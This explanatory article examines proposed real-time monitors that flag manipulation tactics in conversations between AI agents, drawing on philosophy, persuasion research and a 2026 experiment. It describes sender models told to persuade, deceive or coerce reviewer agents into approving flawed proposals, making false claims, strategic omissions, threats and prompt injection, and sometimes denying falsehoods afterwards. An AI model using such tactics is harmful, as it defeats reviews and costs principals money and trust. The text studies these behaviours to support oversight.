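# Real-time monitoring of conversations between AI agents for manipulation tactics

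## Conversations between AI agents and the case for monitoring them

Real-time monitoring of conversations between AI agents is a proposed form of oversight in which one AI system reads the messages that other AI systems send each other, while the exchange is still running, and raises an alert when a message looks manipulative. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses the target's judgement instead of informing it. The monitoring system would look for recognisable tactics for pressing for agreement, such as foot-in-the-door (winning a small yes first so that a larger one comes more easily), false urgency (an invented or exaggerated deadline) and authority claims (a statement that an expert, a rule or a superior backs the request). People have always used these tactics on each other, but AI systems now also bargain, book and approve things by writing to one another, and there may be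 nobody reading their messages. The proposal is a response to this change.

### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates how agents differ from chatbots with the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help draft the reply, whereas an agent can read the message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the reply. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from law and economics. An estate agent's principal, for example, is whoever is selling the house.

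Consumers took up such agents quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, advertising to consumers that it could open a browser, fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf", and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its rival product, Dots, which had previously required a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

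A person still approves some of these actions. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT's Wallet feature also completes purchases with the user's approval.

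The store may well have its own agent to answer that refund request. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Magentic Marketplace* that shoppers and businesses both already had agents, but that designers had built each kind assuming a human would be at the other end. When a shopper's agent reaches a business's agent instead, the conversation is between two agents with different principals.

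AI agents can communicate over ordinary email or chat, or through a shared technical standard. The best-known standard is A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in 2025. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that it is moving to an industry body called the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Each agent publishes a "card", a machine-readable file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and opens a task. The two then exchange messages, which can contain text, files, links or structured data, and the agent that published the card returns the finished product. Neither agent can see the other's tools, memory, model or internal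 plan, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

Agents communicate mostly in text, whatever the channel. The receiving agent's model processes each new message together with its principal's instructions and the conversation so far, then produces either a reply or a command to one of its tools. A seller's agent has no access to the buyer's payment tool, but it can send a message that leads the buyer's agent to use that tool.

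### Payments, approvals and bookings with nobody in between

The clearest demonstration so far of agents trading unsupervised is an office flea market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company that develops the Claude models recruited 69 of its employees, had Claude interview each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain, and then let 69 Claude agents loose in a workplace chat channel. The employees could not step in, and the agents did not go back to them for sign-off. In plain English, with no fixed protocol for offers, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods. One of them received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. (Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.)

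One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one run of the market, this agent advertised for a bicycle and said at the start that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. Rowan's agent replied that it had walked the dusty trails so long that its "boots got holes in 'em", pointed to the bike's tyres and latch, and proposed $55. They settled on $65. The boots were invented, and a monitor would have had to decide whether mentioning them was an appeal to pity or part of the act.

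Agents can also pay each other without human help. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported in June that the card company had launched a service for transactions between agents. When an agent can pay, a bad agreement immediately costs its principal money, even if no one manipulated the agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the seller down from about $1,000 and agreed to pay $900, apparently because it treated the discount as good enough. A hard spending cap on the payment tool would have stopped that purchase, but it wouldn't protect an agent from being talked into a bad deal within its budget. This is part of the case for monitoring the messages themselves.

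Manipulation between agents puts more than money at stake. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, built several workplace scenarios to measure how much one agent can influence another. In the first, an operations agent asks a compliance agent to approve a proposal, and the compliance agent checks it against a written policy on European data protection law. They alternate for at most eight turns, four each, and the compliance agent must submit its decision on the last turn. In other scenarios, an agent reviews code that contains a security flaw, or a draft report that must match a preregistered research plan. In a scheduling scenario, two assistants acting for different users negotiate a meeting slot for up to twelve turns. The approval scenarios resemble work within a single company, where both agents may answer to the same principal. Even so, the reviewing agent is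 there to refuse approval when it should, and a sender that talks it out of refusing defeats the purpose of the review.

### Where a monitor sits and who might run it

A monitor is a separate system that reads the conversation while it runs and can flag a message or conversation as containing a manipulation tactic. It takes no part in the bargaining. It would usually be a classifier, which is software that labels text. Often the classifier produces a score, and its operator sets the threshold at which that score becomes a flag. A language model with written instructions about what to look for can do the same job.

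The receiving agent's principal has the clearest reason to run a monitor, since the sender wants that principal's money or approval. This monitor works much like a spam filter on incoming mail. It can see everything the receiving agent sees, including that agent's budget and instructions, but it sees only the messages from the sender. If a landlord's agent writes that another tenant will take the flat at five o'clock, the monitor can recognise the deadline but has no way to find out whether the other tenant exists.

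A marketplace operator might be able to check what agents tell each other. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, customers' agents and businesses' agents communicate only through a central server, which handles every search, text message, order proposal and payment. The researchers modelled this arrangement partly on platforms like Amazon, eBay and Shopify. Whoever runs such a server can read both sides of each conversation and compare a claim about stock or rival bids with the records. The operator may also take a cut of every completed sale, which would give it a reason not to interrupt one.

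The third party that could run a monitor is the developer of the sending agent, such as OpenAI for Dots or Meta for Muse. A developer may have access to the landlord's instructions to the agent and to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and might see there that the landlord never mentioned another tenant. But the landlord is the developer's customer. All three parties could monitor the same conversation and might disagree, because they have different information and different interests.

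### Reading live and reading the log

Monitoring is "real time" if the flag arrives early enough to change what happens, after the landlord's message but before the tenant's agent pays the deposit. An operator can hold every message until the monitor has passed it, which slows the whole conversation. Alternatively, the monitor can read messages as they are delivered, in which case the receiving agent sees each message immediately and the flag must arrive before the agent acts.

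Software that reads agents' negotiations round by round already exists, though for simpler purposes. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer and seller agents haggled over real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. In each round, GPT-4o read the latest exchange, extracted the current price, and judged whether the buyer had accepted, had walked away or was still bargaining. The negotiation ended as soon as the buyer accepted or walked away. GPT-4o was not asked to look for manipulation, but a monitor that did so would have much the same place in the system.

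Smith and colleagues instead used language models to grade the transcripts of their scenarios. The graders recorded which techniques the influencing agent had used and marked as false any statement that the scenario's documents contradicted. Unlike a live monitor, a reviewer working from a log can see how the conversation ended, which helps because a small request can look innocent until a large one follows it. The reviewer also has time for a slower, more expensive reading and can check facts that did not exist during the conversation. If the "last one in stock" is still on sale a week later, for example, the urgency was false. Log review can support a complaint, a refund claim or a ban on the sender, and it can supply examples for training a better monitor, but it comes too late to prevent the payment of a deposit.

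### How to measure a monitor's accuracy

Four measures describe how often a monitor is right, and an invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose 1,000 conversations pass through a marketplace and 20 of them are manipulative. The monitor flags 65 conversations, of which 16 are manipulative and 49 are innocent.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all conversations that really are manipulative | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
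| Recall | The share of manipulative conversations that the monitor flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | The share of innocent conversations that the monitor flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | The share of flags that are correct | 16 of 65, or about 25% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. This monitor leaves 95% of innocent conversations unflagged, yet about three out of four of its flags are wrong. The same measures work for single messages, but the results can be quite different because one long conversation may contain dozens of innocent messages and a single bad one.

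All four presuppose that somebody knows which conversations really are manipulative. In practice that knowledge comes from people who read the text and label it, and they disagree. Researchers express the extent of their agreement as kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labellers would produce by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If two people check 100 messages for false urgency and each marks 10, with 5 in common, they agree on 90 messages (the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did). Two people marking 10 messages each at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Researchers also use kappa to compare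 a classifier's labels with a person's.

### The argument for monitoring tactics

Smith and colleagues note that influence between agents is often harmless or even welcome, as when two agents negotiate a deal that suits both, or one corrects the other's mistake. A monitor that flagged every attempt at influence would flag every negotiation, so it needs a narrower target. Manipulation tactics are an attractive candidate because they appear in the wording of the messages, the one thing all three possible operators can read. Research on human persuasion has also already named and described many of them.

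The argument has seven premises, and its conclusion is that anyone in a position to run such a monitor on agents' conversations should do so.

1. **Tactics mark manipulation.** When a message contains foot-in-the-door, false urgency or an authority claim, that is good evidence that the sender is trying to get round the receiving agent's judgement.
2. **Tactics change what AI agents do.** Under their influence, receiving agents pay, approve or concede what they would otherwise have refused.
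3. **Classifiers label tactics accurately.** On the messages that agents really write, a monitor finds most of the tactics that are there and seldom reports one that is not.
4. **They do so in time.** The monitor can reach its verdict from the conversation so far, before the receiving agent takes the step that matters.
5. **False alarms are bearable.** At the base rate of manipulation in real traffic, flags on innocent conversations cost less than the true flags are worth.
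6. **Detection survives senders who adapt.** A sender who knows about the monitor, or who learns by trial and error what sets it off, cannot simply reword the tactic and keep its effect.
7. **Some response to a flag improves outcomes.** There is something to do after a flag, whether that is warning the receiving agent, calling in a person or ending the conversation, that leaves principals better off than they would be with no monitor at all.

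## Foot-in-the-door, false urgency and authority claims, and when they count as manipulation

An office manager gives a purchasing agent $5,000 and asks it to buy twenty 27-inch computer screens. A seller's agent offers a suitable model at $230, or $4,600 for all twenty, and suggests starting with two as a trial. The purchasing agent orders two. Ten days later the seller's agent offers the other eighteen at $250 each, including three years of breakdown cover. It adds that the price expires at five o'clock and that an ergonomics adviser recommends the model. Including the two trial screens, the total would be $4,960, just within the budget.

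A monitor looking for the three tactics would find all of them in these messages. An honest seller's agent could have sent the same messages word for word, yet if premise 1 is right, finding the tactics is good evidence that this seller's agent is trying to bypass the purchasing agent's judgement.

| Tactic | What the seller's agent writes | Honest version | Dishonest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | "Why not take two as a trial?" Ten days later: "You've already gone with this model, so shall I put through the other eighteen, with three-year cover?" | Staff have used the two screens for a week and like them | The parcel is stuck in a depot, as the seller's agent can see from its tracking tool, and nobody has tried the screens |
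| Urgency | "This price ends at five o'clock today." | A promotion ends at five, and the price goes up to $285 | The seller will offer the same price tomorrow |
| Authority claim | "Our ergonomics adviser recommends this screen for offices like yours." | An ergonomist tested the screen and recommended it | The seller has no such adviser |

The facts that distinguish the honest and dishonest versions are in a depot, a price list and a staff directory. Researchers use the word "manipulative" in several incompatible ways, so it helps to establish what makes the dishonest versions manipulative before asking how a monitor could find those facts.

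### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues understand influence as changing what someone does indirectly, by working through the target's reasoning instead of forcing the action. They then sort influence by what it does to that reasoning.

| Term | Definition | In the purchase of the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The sender supplies information, arguments or framings, the target takes them into its reasoning, and the requested action becomes the one it prefers | The seller's agent points out that the stand adjusts for height |
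| Deception | The sender changes the target's factual premises by introducing something false | It claims that the stand adjusts for height, and the stand does not |
| Coercion | The sender threatens and imposes costs, and the target complies to avoid them | It threatens to hold back laptops that the office has already ordered |
| Manipulation (one technique of persuasion) | The sender exploits biases and rules of thumb so as to degrade the target's decision-making | It argues that the $460 spent on the trial will go to waste unless the office buys eighteen more |

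Smith and colleagues argue that an agent can be coerced even though it may not experience harm, because it depends on things a sender can damage, such as its access to tools, its performance record or its chance of completing the task.

In this scheme, manipulation is only one of eight persuasion techniques that their graders looked for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines these terms differently, with persuasion covering any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the benign part, in which the persuader is open about the goal and the target can examine the evidence. Manipulation, which includes deception, is the harmful part, in which the influencer deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour by language models in long conversations,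 likewise counts "false authority" and "false pressure" as manipulation.

The invented five o'clock deadline is deception under the first scheme and manipulation under the other two. Two monitors built on different schemes could therefore report very different amounts of manipulation in the same transcripts without either making a mistake. The case for monitoring depends on the broader sense of manipulation, since a buyer has as much reason to worry about an invented deadline as about an appeal to wasted money. That sense must also cover more than lies, because in the dishonest version of foot-in-the-door, everything the seller's agent writes is true.

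### Four accounts of manipulation and their counterexamples

Philosophers have not reached general agreement on what lies, guilt trips, nagging and flattery have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the proposed answers.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. This definition covers framing effects. Patients may be more willing to have an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, without noticing that the wording made the difference. But the definition leaves out a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows what is happening. The target of a guilt trip usually knows too. Some philosophers therefore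 require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, but the teenager does not hide that intention, and a seller's agent does not hide that it wants to sell screens.

Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too narrow if taken literally. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as is popularly claimed, but not nagging or guilt-tripping a friend, who still deliberates. If the idea covers every non-rational influence instead, it is too broad, because it would include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and dressing up for a job interview. More recent versions place the fault in the quality of the deliberation. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons while interfering with it. It is then hard to say which reasons the person ought to have responded to. This is easier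 for a purchasing agent than for a human being, because the office manager wrote down many of the reasons, including size, price, quantity and delivery date.

Under the trickery account, which Robert Noggle put forward in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A liar induces a false belief, a guilt-tripper induces more guilt than the situation warrants, and Iago fills Othello with groundless suspicion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential and credits it with escaping the counterexamples that undermined its rivals, but rejects it. Emotional blackmail is a hard case for the account. A man who threatens to sulk unless his friend comes to the party may be sincere, and the friend who gives in has no false belief or inappropriate emotion.

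Cases like that one led other philosophers to treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. This account misses trickery that involves no pressure, as when Iago drops a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion. Most defenders of the account accept this and say only that some manipulation is pressure. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers nearly every case but doesn't explain why the two share a name. Noggle has more recently proposed that both work by inducing a mistake, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

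Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a definition of manipulation is hopeless. In his view, cases resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, some disagreement between people who label manipulation in transcripts is not error.

An influence can also be manipulative without being wrong. Few philosophers would condemn an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a taxonomy of manipulation by chatbots, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) assess the two separately. They first ask whether the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness or is tailored to the individual, and only then who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether the person can reverse the decision. A monitor that flags tactics addresses only part of the first stage.

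### Getting round the judgement of an AI agent

All four accounts were made for people. Smith and colleagues note that research on AI influencing humans usually distinguishes kinds of influence by how aware the target is and how much autonomy it keeps. Both criteria are hard to apply to an AI target, because nobody yet understands well whether an AI agent can be aware of an influence attempt or has autonomy to lose. Smith and colleagues therefore define their terms by the effect on the decision process.

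We can talk about an agent's judgement in a similar way. A purchasing agent makes a decision based on its principal's instructions and a set of statements that it treats as facts. The nearest thing to effective subliminal advertising would be a message that the agent obeys instead of weighing. Bansal and colleagues tried this in their simulated market with prompt injection, which is text written to resemble the system's own instructions. The stronger of their two variants also used emergency language and threats, so one message can combine urgency with an injected command.

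Deception gives the target false information without interfering with its reasoning. The trickery account is therefore fairly easy to apply to AI agents, since an agent can treat a false statement as true whether or not it has beliefs in any richer sense. The statement need not be a lie. In Smith and colleagues' code-review scenario, the agent that had written the code claimed things it could not have known about how the company ran its software, such as which traffic would reach it, and reviewing agents repeated those claims as fact.

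The sentence "You've already gone with this model" is harder to classify, because it is true and the purchasing agent already knew it. An experimenter can test its effect by running the same agent a hundred times with the sentence and a hundred times without it, which is impossible with a human shopper, who would remember the earlier runs. If the agent accepts the three-year cover far more often with the sentence, although nothing about the screens or the office's needs has changed, then the sentence did something other than inform. The test works less well for deadlines, because removing a true deadline from a message also removes information the agent should have.

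Asking an agent why it agreed is less reliable. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, none of the agents that approved a proposal after a threat gave the threat as a reason. The researchers could not tell whether the arguments had convinced those agents or had only given them a respectable reason to back down.

A sender can sometimes get around the principal even when the agent's reasoning is faultless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joel Rudinow's case of a malingerer who pretends to be suicidal to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him. The psychiatrist does not, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. He has manipulated both of them, though apparently in different ways. Purchasing agents also work under rules. Suppose the office manager lets the agent accept extras of up to $20 a screen without asking,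 and the seller learns this and prices the cover at exactly $20. The agent checks the rule and correctly finds that it may accept.

A workable definition is that a message manipulates a receiving agent when it influences the agent's decision through anything other than true information relevant to the principal's instructions. This is looser than a philosopher would like, because it excludes the hospital case and includes false statements made in good faith.

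Good faith matters because it is unclear whether manipulation requires intent. Marcia Baron argues that recklessness is enough, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and does not care much how the target gets there. Michael Klenk similarly holds that the manipulator neglects whether the method gives the target any reasons. Both accounts fit an agent that learned to mention deadlines when its developer rewarded it for sales. In three approval scenarios tested by Smith and colleagues, senders with no instruction to influence anyone made false claims in 3.5% of conversations, while senders told to persuade but forbidden to fabricate did so in 57%. When asked afterwards whether they had written anything they believed to be false, the persuaders said yes in about a third of the conversations where they had made false claims, compared with more than four-fifths for senders told to deceive.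 Senders that admitted a falsehood probably wrote it deliberately, but those that did not may have been mistaken or may have lied again when asked.

The seller's agent might also be passing on the seller's lie. If the seller wrote the five o'clock deadline into the agent's instructions, the agent has no reason to doubt it, and Smith and colleagues stopped counting such statements as false claims by the agent. The distinction makes no difference to the office, so a monitor that works for the buyer can ignore intent. A marketplace has to consider intent when deciding whether to ban the seller.

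### Foot-in-the-door

In his book *Influence* (1984), the social psychologist Robert Cialdini organised much of the research on human persuasion around six principles: people tend to return favours (reciprocity), act consistently with what they have already done (commitment), follow what others do (social proof), agree with those they like (liking), defer to experts and superiors (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). Foot-in-the-door draws on commitment, and a deadline draws on scarcity. Smith and colleagues' graders used all six principles, plus appeals to group identity and manipulation as their paper narrowly defines it.

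Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser gave foot-in-the-door its name in 1966, after two experiments in Palo Alto, California. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of their paper, describes both. In the first, a caller from a supposed consumers' organization telephoned women chosen at random from the directory. He asked some of them to answer questions about household soaps, then asked the questions if they agreed. He asked others only whether they would be willing to answer, and he only described the organization to a third group. Three days later, the women got a much larger request, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. In the group that had been asked the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 33.3% in the group asked only about their willingness to answer, 27.8% in the group that had heard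 the description, and 22% in a control group that had received no earlier call.

Those percentages include every woman Freedman and Fraser approached, even the third or so who turned down the first request. None of those who refused later agreed to the visit, so nearly 80% of the women who answered the questions must have agreed to it. Comparing that figure with the control group's 22% would be a mistake, because people who say yes to one caller are probably readier to say yes to the next.

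Textbooks more often describe the second experiment, which involved 112 residents. Researchers asked most of them either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition about safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked everyone to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide much of the front of the house. Fewer than 20% of the control group agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign and 47% across the other three groups that had received a small request. The paper does not give the share who agreed to the small request, although some later accounts report that nearly everyone did. The study therefore shows that an earlier request raised compliance, but not how much of the effect depended on people having agreed to it.

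Later research found weaker effects than these. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon, found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, about 58% would agree when the technique was used and 42% when it wasn't. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. They add that no one has ever reproduced an effect as large as the original.

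The usual explanation is self-perception. Someone who does a small favour comes to see herself as a person who does such things, which makes her more likely to agree to the larger request. If so, a more demanding first favour should work better, but the 1984 meta-analysis did not find this. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) identified six processes that the technique may set off, including commitment, conformity and reactance (resistance to feeling pushed). Some of these presumably make people less likely to agree.

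Foot-in-the-door would probably work poorly in the sale of the screens, at least with a human buyer, because the 1984 meta-analysis found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as road safety. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the second request came at once or two days later, and from the same person or a different one. The technique raised compliance in three of the four combinations, but when the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than a control group who heard only the large request. In a conversation between two agents that lasts a few minutes, the same agent also makes both requests in quick succession, so the seller's agent may have done well to wait ten days. Language models learned from human writing but may not share these human habits, and experiments on models are needed to find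 out.

Foot-in-the-door takes at least two requests, so no single message can show it. "Why not take two as a trial?" is good advice to a cautious buyer, and the purchasing agent might have proposed it itself. Even when the second request arrives, the pattern is normal for a business relationship that starts with a small order. An observer has to know whether the buyer learned anything from the trial. If staff have tried the screens, they have, and it is fair for the seller's agent to mention the trial. If the parcel is still in the depot, they have learned nothing, and the seller's agent is using the earlier agreement alone to sell $4,500 worth of goods.

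### False urgency

Experiments on scarcity mostly concern quantity. In a 1975 experiment, Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole had students rate a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. The students found the cookie from the nearly empty jar more desirable, though no better tasting. Scarce things are often good, so people treat scarcity as a sign of quality. Deadlines are thought to work partly the same way and partly by leaving people less time to think and compare offers.

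The second part is doubtful for AI agents. A purchasing agent told at two o'clock about a five o'clock deadline has time to read fifty other sellers' terms, but it may not have time to get an answer from an office manager who is in meetings all afternoon. Even if the deadline has little effect on the model's reasoning, it could still cut the human principal out of the decision, and an agent that would normally have asked about the extra cover might accept it on its own.

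Urgency is false only if the deadline is, so an observer must know what happens to the price after five. Some cases fall in between. The price might go up by one dollar at five, making the statement true but the urgency exaggerated. Or the seller might really raise the price to $285, only because buyers who have to decide today shop around less. On the trickery account there is nothing wrong with that deadline, since it is real, but on the pressure account it may well be manipulative. Smith and colleagues' scheme allows for both readings. They list scarcity as a persuasion technique, which covers any emphasis on the limited time for which a request is useful. Under coercion they define "time-pressure manufacture", in which the sender artificially closes off the chance to delay, revise or learn more. Neither definition requires a false statement, and their graders scored scarcity but not time-pressure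 manufacture.

### Authority claims

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, first published in 1963, are the classic evidence for the power of authority. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were secretly fake. In the original study, 26 of 40 men went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In a later variation, the orders came from someone who appeared to be another volunteer, and only 4 of 20 obeyed to the end. Critics have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram was also studying orders from someone in the room, whereas a seller's agent that mentions an adviser gives no orders.

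An authority claim offers a shortcut. Neither a purchasing agent nor most people can test a screen for eye strain, so it is usually sensible to defer to an expert who has. Deferring goes wrong if the expert does not exist, or if the endorsement is weaker or narrower than the message implies. The adviser might earn a commission on each sale, or might have recommended the screen for a photographer's studio with very different lighting. An observer needs to know that the adviser exists, is competent, said this, and said it about offices like the buyer's. If the seller's agent claimed instead that the office manager had already approved the order, the purchasing agent's own principal could confirm whether that was true.

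Some appeals to authority are closer to threats. "Your finance director will want to know why you turned this down" invokes a superior but gives no reason to think the screens are any good. Smith and colleagues defined invoking someone who can overrule the target as a coercion technique, but decided not to score it because it overlapped with ordinary authority claims.

In some kinds of work, honest senders can hardly avoid appealing to authority. Smith and colleagues' definition of the tactic includes aligning a request with legitimate higher-level instructions or goals. An agent seeking approval under a data protection policy will quote the policy, and a reviewer would be right to distrust one that didn't. The study's graders found appeals to authority in 87% of the conversations in which a sender was trying to persuade. False claims were much rarer, so many of those conversations contained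 an appeal to authority but nothing that the scenario's documents contradicted. That does not make these senders honest, because their task was to win approval for something the reviewer should have refused. But the appeal to authority did not set the dishonest conversations apart.

### Tactics without manipulation, and manipulation without tactics

A message can contain a tactic or not, and it can be manipulative or not, and all four combinations occur.

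| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactic present** | The seller's agent invents the five o'clock deadline | The promotion really does end at five |
| **No tactic** | An accurate list of features leaves out a fault that the seller knows about | The same list mentions the fault |

Monitors are designed with invented deadlines in mind, and research settings can make these look like the typical case. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels 17 manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages during the conversation, including scarcity and appeals to authority. Every participant in their main experiment talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, so the labels could never cast suspicion on a harmless one. On an open market, most sellers' agents may have no objective worse than selling screens at a profit.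 Studies of people suggest that even a correct label is a poor guide to the damage done. Shen and colleagues measured belief change in 1,035 people who had talked to a chatbot, and scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how far their beliefs had moved.

The honest deadline shows why premise 1 is less secure than it sounds. A seller's agent that knew about the price rise and kept quiet would be doing the buyer a disservice, so honest agents ought to write sentences that contain the tactic. How much a tactic reveals depends on how much more often manipulative senders use it:

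odds of manipulation given the tactic = odds before × P(tactic | manipulative) / P(tactic | honest)

In an invented example, 2% of conversations are manipulative, and deadlines appear in 60% of those and 30% of honest ones. A manipulative conversation is then twice as likely as an honest one to contain a deadline, and seeing a deadline raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to about 4%. If only 3% of honest conversations contained a deadline, a manipulative one would be 20 times as likely to contain one, and the probability would rise to about 29%.

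The ratio is far higher for *false* urgency, since an honest sender would state a false deadline only by mistake. Premise 1 is therefore close to true by definition if "tactic" means an invented deadline, a nonexistent expert or an empty trial. But a monitor reading the messages sees only mentions of a deadline, an expert or a trial, which are much weaker evidence of manipulation.

Some messages contain neither a tactic nor manipulation. For example, the seller's agent gives the size, resolution, ports and price, and mentions that some screens from this batch flicker when connected through a docking station. The office uses docking stations, so the purchasing agent looks elsewhere.

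If the last item on that list is removed, the message contains no deadline, expert or earlier favour, and every statement in it is true, but the purchasing agent buys twenty screens that flicker. Smith and colleagues call this strategic omission, which they define as withholding something critical while offering partial truths that create a misleading impression. They do not score it, because a grader would have no false statement to find. Omission is also hard to define in practice. Nobody expects a seller's agent to mention that a competitor charges $210, but most people would expect it to mention the flicker, particularly if the buyer had asked about docking stations. The difference depends on what buyers are entitled to assume, which varies from one market to another.

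Another of their scenarios takes this further. Two research agents share a forum, and one has a hidden instruction to draw the other away from its line of work without inventing any facts. It can do so only by choosing which results to publish and how to present them. One suggested method is to run genuine tests and use the spread of the scores to argue that the other agent's promising result is within random variation. An honest scientist might post the same argument, and a reader who checked every number on the forum would find no errors.

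## Whether these tactics change what AI agents do

According to premise 2, these tactics lead receiving agents to pay, approve or concede what they would otherwise have refused. The ideal test would compare two sets of conversations that differ only in the tactic. In the first systematic experiment on AI agents influencing each other, Smith and colleagues instead compared senders ordered to win with senders that had no such orders. The result shows how much a sender trying to win can influence a receiving agent, but gives much less evidence about which of its tactics caused the effect.

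### Reviewing agents under pressure

For the three approval scenarios, the researchers wrote six proposals that a competent reviewer should reject. Three raise data protection problems. One is a dashboard that scores employees on their Slack activity for performance reviews, without the required impact assessment. Two are pieces of code, one that produces partly predictable login tokens and one that gets some invoices wrong by a cent. The last is a report on impulsivity in dogs that leaves out a preregistered analysis but states that it followed the plan throughout.

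Six models played the sender (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6) and three played the reviewer (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B). Every sender faced every reviewer about 100 times per proposal and condition. In the baseline condition, the sender presented the proposal and accepted whatever the reviewer decided. In the other three, it had to get approval no matter what, by persuasion without invented facts in one condition, by deception in another, and by coercion in the third. In the coercion condition, the sender also had tools for applying pressure, such as one for filing a report against the reviewer. The runs took place in late August and early September 2026 and produced almost 44,000 usable conversations.

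Reviewers approved 8% of the proposals at baseline, 27% under persuasion, 40% under deception and 14% under coercion. Smith and colleagues calculated two estimates of the effect from these results, both in percentage points.

| Sender's instruction | Effect across all conversations | Effect among valid attempts | Share of conversations that were valid attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +19 | +18 | 37% |
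| Deceive | +31 | +36 | 58% |
| Coerce | +6 | +15 | 20% |

The first estimate measures what happens when a sender receives the instruction, whether or not it obeys. The second includes only conversations in which the sender tried the assigned method and broke no other rule. It excludes conversations in which a persuader invented a fact or any sender offered to fix the proposal. It includes a deceiver's conversation only if the deceiver made a false claim and admitted it afterwards.

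The estimates differ most for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its conversations. Those refusals pull down the first estimate and disappear from the second. But the conversations that remain are a selected group, with different senders in different proportions, so the 15 points may partly reflect the selection. The researchers therefore calculated a third estimate that uses every conversation:

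effect of an attempt = effect of the instruction ÷ rise in the share of conversations with an attempt

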